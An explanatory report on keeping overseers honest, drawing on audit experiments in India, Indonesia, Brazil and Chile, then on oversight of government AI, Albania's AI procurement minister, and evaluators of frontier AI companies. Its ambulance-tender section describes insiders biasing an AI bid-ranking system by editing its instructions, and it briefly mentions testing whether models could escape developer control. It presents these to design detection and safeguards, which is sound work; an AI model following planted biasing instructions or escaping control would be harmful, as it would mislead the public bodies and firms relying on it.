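A lack of complaints is weak evidence that corruption is low. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study of eBay in which 99.1% of feedback was positive, at a time when sellers could retaliate against buyers who complained. They also cite research suggesting that Kenyan communities kept quiet about corruption in a World Bank project because they feared losing later projects.

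They therefore recommend making employees feel safe enough to complain before stepping up enforcement. An office might start by investigating 20% of accused officials and 2% of the others, and later move to 50% and 5%. Because the ratio stays at ten to one, an investigation reveals no more about who complained than before. If complaints then fall, it is probably because corruption has fallen, not because employees have become more afraid.

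Waiting for several people to accuse the same official, as a safeguard against lies, can weaken the evidence. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model an abuser with several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the abuser's gain, each victim is more willing to report if others do too. Reports then depend partly on whether victims expect others to report, and can become almost worthless as evidence of what happened. One remedy Pei and Strulovici propose is a lighter punishment. An agency may therefore get more believable reports with a moderate penalty that it imposes reliably than with a ruinous one.

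## Protections for overseers that have been tested in the field

In theory, an overseer stays honest if an honest report pays better than a false one. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had nearly the opposite incentive, because the factories they audited chose and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when the state's pollution regulator let the researchers change this arrangement for about half the plants in two industrial regions.

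### Auditors the factory can't choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. From the start, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports.

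These rules did not keep auditors honest. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that auditing a textile plant properly cost around 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the work.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

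- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so no money came from the plant.
- They arranged back-checks, which are second, independent measurements. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied the auditor's fee to accuracy.

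The researchers measured accuracy by the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, scaled by how much such readings normally vary. They averaged the gaps for water and for air separately, then averaged the two. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost. Auditors also had nothing to gain by inventing pollution, as they might have if they were paid for each violation they reported.

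Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but they did not stop. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of readings just under the limit, while only 14% of back-check readings fell in that range.

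Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms, and an agency that only screened auditors for honesty would probably have missed much of the problem.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much readings vary from plant to plant. The fall was mainly in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

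The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

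### Four changes at once

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

The bonus started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, after falling through the first. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since anything else that changed for these plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked by themselves. After a recent back-check at a plant under the old system, auditors' reports on such plants became more accurate.

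Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to expect the parts to work better together. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the money and file the same false report. An auditor who faces back-checks may still want a reputation for leniency if plants choose their auditors. Random assignment alone would leave the price of an audit too low to pay for the samples. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore get very little benefit.

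A permanent version would also face problems that the experiment avoided. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, but a regulator would need a regular source, such as a levy on the plants. The researchers also ran the lottery. If the regulator's own staff ran it, they could sell the choice of auditor, which is why Madagascar's customs service moved its lottery to an outside body. Roughly 30% of plants in each group also filed no audit in a given year. If the dirtiest plants are less likely to file, as the results suggest, better auditors will miss some of the worst pollution.

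Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years.

### Auditing every road

The Gujarat reform made auditors more honest. An agency can also send existing auditors out more often, but this could give a corrupt auditor more people to take bribes from. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested more frequent audits in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel, in a project worth about $8,900 on average.

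The government's audit agency normally had a 4% chance of visiting any given village. In randomly selected subdistricts containing 283 of the villages, the agency announced before construction started that it would audit every project.

Olken needed a measure of theft that did not rely on the auditors. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Because some sand and gravel always gets lost during construction, the team also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

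Audits of road projects reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimated fall ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Officials had stolen by overstating quantities rather than prices, which makes sense because the price of gravel is easier to check than the amount under a road.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where officials knew auditors were coming. Corrupt auditors do not seem to be the main reason, since their ratings tended to agree with those of Olken's engineers. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such findings are suspicious but do not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In terms of the honesty condition, the reform raised the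 chance of an audit to 100% but left the chance of a serious penalty low.

The auditors also read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials risked being embarrassed and losing votes. The audits had the largest effect in villages where the head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing there.

The audits also seem to have shifted some corruption into hiring. Auditors looked at the accounts and the construction site but did not ask who had been given work. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had someone working on it. People with many social ties in the village, whom officials could also have trusted, were not clearly more likely to get work, which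 weakens the explanation that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken considers the evidence for favouritism suggestive but not definitive.

Even if the hiring was favouritism, the village probably lost less than before, because a nephew hired to work on the road may still do the work, while undelivered gravel leaves the road worse. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. These figures exclude the value of a longer-lasting road.

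Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The average combines two different results. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. Workers had a personal reason to ask about missing pay, whereas everyone in the village would have gained only a little from thicker gravel, so each person could leave it to somebody else to complain. Villagers can therefore oversee wages or food rations well, but road building needs professional auditors.

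### Courts and voters in Brazil

Village heads in Java had little to fear from the courts, but Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that Brazilian mayors had more reason to fear them. Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, has selected municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

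The CGU's procedure leaves few opportunities for bribery. If the draw that selects towns is fair, nobody can pay to keep a town off the list. The CGU also selects the projects within each town at random. Auditors who find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects must notify head office, which decides whether to extend the inspection. The auditors travel in teams of 10 to 15, earn high salaries and are hired through a competitive exam.

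Avis and colleagues believe that the pay and the teamwork discourage bribery, and they cite earlier research that found no sign of auditors manipulating their reports. But they did not compare these auditors with others who were paid less or worked alone, so the study does not show how much either feature helps.

The researchers compared municipalities undergoing a repeat audit with those undergoing their first. A lottery had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was about 8% lower in those with an earlier audit. Mismanagement that did not involve corruption was no lower, which suggests that the audits deterred officials from stealing but did not make them more competent.

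Mayors also learned from audits elsewhere. In towns with local media, an additional audit in a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%. Publishing the results is therefore worthwhile even for people who don't vote in the audited town.

An audit can reduce corruption because voters remove dishonest mayors, or because mayors behave better to win re-election or avoid prosecution. Avis and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of these effects to the data. In the model, fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors had good reason for this fear, because an earlier audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely.

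The 72% depends on the model's assumptions and is less certain than the 8%. But second-term mayors help to separate the motives, because they cannot run again. The model predicts that a 10% increase in the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. Elections add to the effect, but most of it would remain without them.

This is consistent with the result from Java, where the threat of losing an election seemed to matter a good deal. Prosecution was unlikely there, so voters were the main people who could punish an official. Earlier research in Brazil also found that voters punished corrupt mayors when audit results came out before an election. An auditor's report has an effect only if somebody acts on it, and in Brazil the courts appear to have acted more than the voters did.

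Avis and colleagues summarise two other studies that help with deciding how often to audit and whether to announce it. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the effect later faded. Officials there could anticipate the audits, whereas Brazilian mayors cannot. In a 2009 experiment, the CGU told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of their purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. A one-in-four chance of an audit may therefore achieve much of what a guaranteed audit would, at a quarter of the cost. Olken suspected the same about Java but did not test it.

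### Audits that made buyers avoid auctions

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits in Chile discouraged public bodies from buying through open auctions. These bodies can also buy directly from a supplier they pick, if they give a justification. The government had been promoting auctions, and the national comptroller's staff had assumed that audits would encourage them.

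In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller used a secret score to help decide whom to audit. Public bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below, although the two groups were otherwise much alike. Just above the cutoff, the share of spending through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Because the cutoff changed whether a body was audited in only a minority of cases, the effect on those bodies must have been larger, but Gerardino and colleagues consider the data too weak to estimate its size.

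More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that buyers described as emergencies. This justification is easy to abuse, because almost any purchase becomes urgent if the buyer waits long enough.

The comptroller then agreed to record exactly what its auditors checked in 105 contracts.

| | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 19 | 51 |
| Faults found per contract | 1.8 | 4.5 |
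| Contracts with a fault serious enough for a formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

Auditors found a fault in roughly 9% of their checks, whether or not the contract was auctioned. Buyers who used auctions were no more careless at each step, but auctions involved more steps where they could make mistakes. After an audit, buyers learned that they could cut their faults by more than half by avoiding auctions, even if they were no more careful.

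Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 procurement officers, and 73% thought that having even minor faults discovered would be at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Few expected dismissal or criminal charges, but many feared a reprimand or damage to their career. The survey also makes other explanations less likely. The median officer spent only five hours on an audit, so the audits had not left officers too busy to organise auctions, and few believed that purchases in an audit year would escape later scrutiny.

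The change had drawbacks. Suppliers became less likely to win contracts from public bodies they had never sold to, while local and small firms became more likely to win them. Among goods with comparable units, which made up only about 2% of spending, prices rose by an estimated 10% to 15% where buyers had moved away from auctions. This figure may not apply to other purchases. The shift away from auctions was about half as large in the second year, partly because other public bodies had their own audits and caught up.

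This can happen without corruption, and Chile ranked as the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries at the time. But it would help a corrupt buyer, whose emergency contracts are less conspicuous when honest colleagues sign them too. The World Bank's 2003 reform had a similar result.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check a random sample of the steps in an auction, so that auctions and direct contracts get equal scrutiny. They also suggest spending more time on whether an emergency was real, or more frequent audits of bodies that award many direct contracts. None of these remedies has been tested in an experiment. Checking emergencies seems the most promising place to start, because a false emergency does more harm than a missing signature in an open auction, and auditors don't have to overlook anything to find it.

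### Threats, dismissal and lost business

Most of these protections were designed against bribery or theft, but the Gujarat reform also removed a form of pressure on auditors. Before the reform, a plant could drop an auditor who reported its pollution honestly, and other plants might then avoid that auditor. The reform ended plants' say in who audited them and what the auditor earned. This is good evidence that overseers become more honest when the people they oversee cannot take away their income, though the back-checks and the bonus also contributed.

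**Rotation.** Gujarat's three-year limit was already a form of rotation, but auditors under it still falsely reported almost three in ten readings as legal. The limit forced a plant to change its auditor eventually, but the plant chose the next one. Rotation could do more if someone else chose. Olken recommends considering it for auditors who return to the same villages, since they might learn whom to ask for a bribe. But auditors need time to understand complicated accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time in fields such as finance.

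**Anonymous reporting.** In a third of the Javanese villages, Olken's team sent out an anonymous comment form with the meeting invitations, because villagers might fear retaliation for complaining in public. People returned about 140 forms per meeting. When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing spending fell by an estimated 5 to 9 points, although some of these estimates could be due to chance. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall. The comments in those villages were also more favourable even though more money was missing, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who supported the project.

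Adding the forms to the invitations did not lead villagers to raise more corruption-related problems, but it did make meetings more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or asking for an outside audit. Olken thinks the summary of comments, which his team read aloud, showed villagers that others agreed with them. People who are afraid to be the only one to object may need to know that others agree more than they need a secret channel. Still, only a few meetings in every hundred took serious action.

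**Secure tenure.** None of the four studies compared overseers who were easy to dismiss with those who were not. Avis and colleagues cite research that found much less corruption in US states with elected supreme court judges than in states with appointed ones. Elected judges may find it easier to rule against the politicians who would otherwise have appointed them. But states differ in many other ways, and elections can also put pressure on judges, as when bail judges changed their decisions just before a vote. The case for secure tenure therefore rests mainly on the theory that an overseer who cannot lose her job is harder to threaten, though in theory a corrupt overseer would also be harder to remove.

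Brazil's audit teams are the closest example of shared decisions in the four studies, but nobody has compared them with auditors who work alone. Sharing a decision can do harm if every member has a veto, as in Punjab.

The evidence is weakest on protecting overseers from violence. None of the four experiments and lotteries recorded whether anyone threatened the auditors, and researchers could not ethically expose inspectors to threats to see how they respond. Results from places where factories only threatened to take their business elsewhere may not hold where criminal groups own the factories. Since better pay brought Italian mayors more attacks, an agency that makes its overseers hard to bribe should plan for their physical safety at the same time.

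### The protections compared

| Protection | Threat it meets | Evidence | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of overseers | The overseen pick a lenient overseer | Part of the Gujarat package, which cut false reports by about 80% | An outside body that runs the draw and can confirm that every case entered it | Staff keep valuable cases out of the draw, as in Madagascar |
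| Pay from a central fund | Loss of business after an honest report | Part of the Gujarat package | A fee that covers the real cost of the work, and back-checks | The overseer keeps the fee and takes a side payment too |
| Back-checks with a bonus for accuracy | False reports and skipped work | Part of the Gujarat package; reported pollution jumped when the bonus began | Checkers who do not compete with the overseers or depend on them | Checkers and overseers begin to collude |
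| Certain audits | Theft by officials who expect no visit | Missing spending in Java fell from 27.7% to 19.2% | Findings strong enough to support a penalty | Officials move to favours that auditors do not check, such as hiring relatives |
| Public lottery for audits | Officials who predict an audit or pay to avoid one | Corruption in Brazil was 8% lower after an earlier audit | Courts or voters who act on the results | Little deterrence where nobody punishes what the auditors find |
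| Equal scrutiny of different procedures | Audits that drive buyers to less open procedures | Proposed after the Chilean study but not tested | Auditors who examine the reason for each exception | Long checklists make the more open procedure riskier for the buyer |
| Anonymous reporting | Retaliation against people who complain | Comment forms in Java reduced missing spending when schools distributed them | Distribution that the accused cannot control | Local leaders give the forms to their supporters |
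| Rotation | Long relationships between overseer and overseen | Not tested separately; Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Someone other than the overseen to choose the successor | The overseen replace one lenient overseer with another |
| Secure tenure | Dismissal for an honest report | Not tested in these studies | A fair way to remove corrupt overseers | A captured overseer stays in the job |
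| Shared decisions | Bribes or threats aimed at one person | Brazil uses audit teams, but their effect is unmeasured | Members who do not depend on the same boss | One boss silences everyone, or each member can demand a bribe for approval |

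## Officials who oversee AI used in government decisions

A government that uses AI to rank job applicants or bids usually makes an official responsible for checking the results. A firm can bribe or threaten this official just as it could a customs inspector. But the main laws and guidelines on overseeing AI focus mostly on whether officials understand the system and have the power to overrule it. They contain very little about officials who use that power because they have been bribed or threatened.

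### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in each case, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
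- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

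Neither article mentions an overseer's conflicts of interest. An official could meet every requirement while owning shares in one of the bidders or owing their job to the mayor. The Act does require the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems to be independent of the companies they assess. Other laws partly address overseers' conflicts. EU procurement rules, for example, require public buyers to prevent conflicts of interest among staff who run a tender or can influence its outcome. It is less clear whether those rules cover a contractor who maintains the ranking software.

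One part of Article 14 does make bribery harder. When an AI system identifies somebody from a distance, for instance by face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Somebody who wants to buy a false match therefore has to bribe both of them, though bribing one is enough to suppress a true match, because either can refuse to confirm it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

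These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, so a system that scored candidates for the civil service would normally need human oversight under Article 14. Public procurement is not on the list, so software that ranks bids for a road contract would probably fall outside the article, even though the contract may be worth far more than a civil service job.

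### Overseers who cannot check and overseers who may not act

Many governments have made human oversight a condition of using algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others go further. For example, a Washington State law allows agencies to use face recognition for important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

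Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking that these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and software companies can then blame the low-level employee who approved the result. The evidence on bail judges who overrode a risk score mostly supports the first point, but the evidence on child protection teams suggests that some people can do this work under the right conditions.

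Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the explanation, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This could also prevent some corruption, because rival firms could object to a slanted criterion before it was used to award any contracts. However, a review before launch cannot catch later bribery. In Langkat, officials allegedly added the test they needed after the selection had begun, so later changes to a system would need the same review.

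The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a similar criticism in 2025. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong:

- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases over to a person.
- Its advice does not influence the person's judgement.
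- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The person has the authority to decide.
- People and machines together do better than either alone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also notes that officials with the formal power to override a system may be afraid to do so in case the system turns out to be right.

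Green and the EDPS are much more concerned that overseers lack competence and authority than that they might be corrupt, but giving overseers both can make corruption worse. Nobody would have gained much by bribing Ofqual's advisory group, because it could not change a grade. If a government gives such a group real power, parents and schools have a reason to pressure its members. Training has a similar effect, because an overseer who understands the system well knows which false reason for an override will sound convincing. Governments should still give overseers training and authority, but they need to add safeguards against bribery and threats at the same time.

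The newer *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap, though it offers a detailed framework for organising oversight. It distinguishes people who correct single results as they appear, developers who watch for problems across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. For each group, an organisation should ask whether the overseers have the right information, notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly and can intervene. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

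Gaube and colleagues raise issues close to corruption but do not discuss bribes or conflicts of interest. They warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI results quickly, note that attackers can target the oversight itself, and ask organisations to write down the overseers' "intentions", meaning their goals and priorities. They also allow the same person to use a system and oversee it, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of a scan. This is sensible in a hospital, but in procurement it would let an official who wants a certain firm to win check the AI's ranking of the firms.

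Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it can make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They point out that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by a computer, which gives an organisation a reason to add a person who does very little. They suggest asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. An agency worried about corruption should also ask who can promote, pay or dismiss the person in the loop.

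### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians use government services. It later gained speech and a digital avatar, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become a minister in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's promise that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a politician remained answerable for what it did.

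In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people over tenders at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella. They had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), the prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The group's alleged leaders, two businessmen, avoided arrest at first.

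Prosecutors allege that the group used intimidation and violence to make rival firms withdraw their complaints, some of which could have changed who won. They accuse three other businessmen of helping with false invoices and sham bids. The investigation also led to the suspension of a senior officer in the Tirana police's crime investigation department. If that officer was involved, a threatened bidder would have had good reason not to go to the police.

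By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money, IntelliNews reports. The prosecutors also alleged that officials had received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Police arrested one of the alleged leaders at the end of that month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

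The High Court later lifted the former director's house arrest. In early November she was still under investigation, had to report to the police twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. There are no reported convictions in the case. The accusations are against people, and none involves Diella choosing a winner.

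Diella does not appear to be evaluating tenders yet. In October 2026 the economy minister said AI would be used in procurement from that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. But in a November speech, which the government published in MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was only now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. He said Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, from setting technical specifications and price limits to evaluating bids. The government now says people will continue to make the decisions. This plan is more cautious than the one Rama announced in 2025, though 24 Orë's *Rama* reported in the same month as the speech that he was aiming for procurement entirely through AI.

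Under the plan, Diella would collect information about each firm from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to gather certificates for every bid. Officials would find it harder to reject a firm over a missing document. But a false entry in a register, such as an invented tax debt, could count against a firm in every tender. This would create a reason to bribe the clerks who maintain the registers, so firms should be able to see and correct their files before they bid.

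Rama also defended the current system by saying that only 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU, and that contracts awarded without a published notice had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%. These figures are generally good signs, but the scheme that the prosecutors describe would not show up in them, because a sham bid makes a rigged tender look competitive. Even software that evaluated bids perfectly would not protect a losing firm whose owner has received death threats. Somebody would have to notice that firms were withdrawing complaints and find out why.

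### Lying to a person and lying to a machine

Automated checks may also change how honest bidders are. Earlier experiments found that people cheat more when they report to a machine than to a person, but nobody could catch the cheaters in those experiments. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a check and a penalty.

In one experiment, 170 students at a German university each drew a numbered card from 1 to 6 in private and reported the number. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported. Unknown to the students, nearly all the cards were 2s, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

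The winner then went through a lottery-based check, in which each point of exaggeration added ten percentage points to the chance of a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of keeping €90 and a 40% chance of getting only €15, for an average of €60. Honestly reporting the 2 paid €30.

A person ran the check for some students and a computer program ran it for others. The odds were the same in both cases. Some students knew the rules of the check, while the others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

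| Who checked | Students knew the rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but not to the maximum | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine | Yes | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | No | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine | No | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Whether a machine or a person checked made no significant difference when students knew the rules. When the rules were hidden, students who lied exaggerated more to the machine, by an average of 3.7 points compared with 3.1 to the person. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the groups.

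The comparison between person and machine under hidden rules is based on only 39 liars, and the difference is barely significant. Hiding the machine's rules had a much clearer effect, raising average exaggeration from 2.4 to 3.7 points. Still, the participants were students playing for a prize, whereas a contractor that lies about its equipment risks its business. The experiment also did not test capture, because the students could not bribe the human auditor and the auditor had no discretion to sell.

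If contractors behave like the participants in this experiment, an agency that uses AI to check bids should tell firms how likely it is to verify their claims and what happens to those who lie. It does not have to reveal which claims it will check. Secrecy about the check seems to have encouraged the boldest liars in the experiment, though secrecy can be useful elsewhere, as in the proposal to hide inspectors' bonuses from the firms they inspect.

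### Who could sell what in a system that ranks bids

People keep the same five powers over an automated procedure when it uses AI. For example, in an invented tender for ambulances, a health ministry's AI system reads each bid and gives it a quality score out of 100. The cheapest bid gets a price score of 100, and a bid that costs 10% more gets 90.9. The system then combines the two scores.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
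|---|---|---|
| Price | €5.0 million | €5.5 million |
| Price score | 100 | 90.9 |
| Quality score | 60 | 80 |
| Total if price counts for 60% and quality for 40% | 84.0 | **86.5** |
| Total if price counts for 70% and quality for 30% | **88.0** | 87.6 |

Firm B should win under the ministry's usual weights of 60% and 40%. Firm A could pay or threaten several people to change that.

| Power | Whom Firm A could approach | What it would get | Record that could show it |
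|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | The official who sets the weights | A weight of 70% for price | Dated drafts of the criteria and the weights in similar tenders |
| Administering the system | The ministry's IT staff or the software supplier | A lower quality score for Firm B, or advice on what the AI rewards | Access logs and an independent rerun of the ranking |
| Granting exceptions | The head of the purchasing unit | A direct contract without a ranking | Treasury payments compared with the list of ranked tenders |
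| Overriding the result | The evaluation committee | A decision to prefer the second-ranked bid | The override log and the committee's reasons |
| Reviewing complaints | The complaint board, its technical adviser or Firm B | A dismissed or withdrawn complaint | A register of all complaints, including withdrawn ones |

An official who sets the scoring weights before anyone bids may still know that Firm A is usually the cheapest, and could favor it by giving price more weight. A single decision to weight price at 70% does not prove favoritism, because price may matter more for some goods. It becomes suspicious if the ministry departs from its usual weights mainly when Firm A is likely to bid.

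The administrator could make Firm A win by lowering Firm B's quality score from 80 to 73, or, more discreetly, by adding a sentence to the AI's written instructions that tells it to value a feature only Firm A's ambulances have. An outside body could detect either change if it held sealed copies of the bids, the software and the approved instructions, and ran the ranking again. Some AI systems give slightly different scores each time, so the outside body would have to run the ranking repeatedly. If Firm B scored between 78 and 82 in twenty runs, the official score of 73 would need an explanation.

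Rerunning the AI cannot reveal a leak, because an employee could tell Firm A which phrases earn high scores without changing anything in the system. The ministry could look for signs of this by having engineers score a sample of bids without seeing the firms' names. If the engineers repeatedly rate Firm A's proposals much lower than the AI does, the firm may have learned to tailor them to the AI. Even if it learned this honestly from past results, the ministry needs to correct the scoring.

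Officials can also use the power to stop the system, a safeguard under Article 14, to make exceptions. The head of the unit could claim that the AI is malfunctioning, switch it off and let a committee choose the ambulances instead. The ministry should record who stopped the system and why, which procedure replaced it and who won. An engineer from outside the unit should check whether there was a fault.

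If the AI misreads one of Firm B's certificates and ranks Firm B second, Firm A only has to pay the committee to leave the mistake alone. The override log would be empty, and only a random re-check of accepted rankings could reveal the problem.

Firm B can complain effectively only if it knows why it lost, so it should receive its own scores and the reasons for them. The complaint board also needs a way to assess the bids without the ministry's AI, because a rerun with biased instructions would repeat the bias. If Firm B withdraws its complaint, an official from outside the ministry should ask it why in private, and the board should be able to continue the case without the firm.

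Article 14 would help with only some of this, even if a government chose to apply it to procurement. It covers oversight by the person who watches the system and can override or stop it. The official who sets the weights, the employee who edits the AI's instructions and the manager who approves a direct contract could each decide who supplies the ambulances without being an overseer in that sense. If a ministry trained and monitored only its evaluation committee, Firm A would still have four other ways to win.

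## Auditors, evaluators and regulators of AI companies

A health ministry that ranks bids with AI will probably rent a model from one of a few large companies. The ministry can check how the model scores bids for ambulances, but not whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Auditors, evaluators and regulators check for these dangers, and the companies stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the findings.

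### Who checks the most advanced models

The large AI companies employ safety staff who test models and can warn against a release. These employees see the most, but the company can fire them and decides what they publish. Those who own company shares can also lose money if their warning delays a product.

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes from donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. But the companies give METR free use of their models, and it can test unreleased models only with their permission.

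Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A client that dislikes its result can still hire a different evaluator next time.

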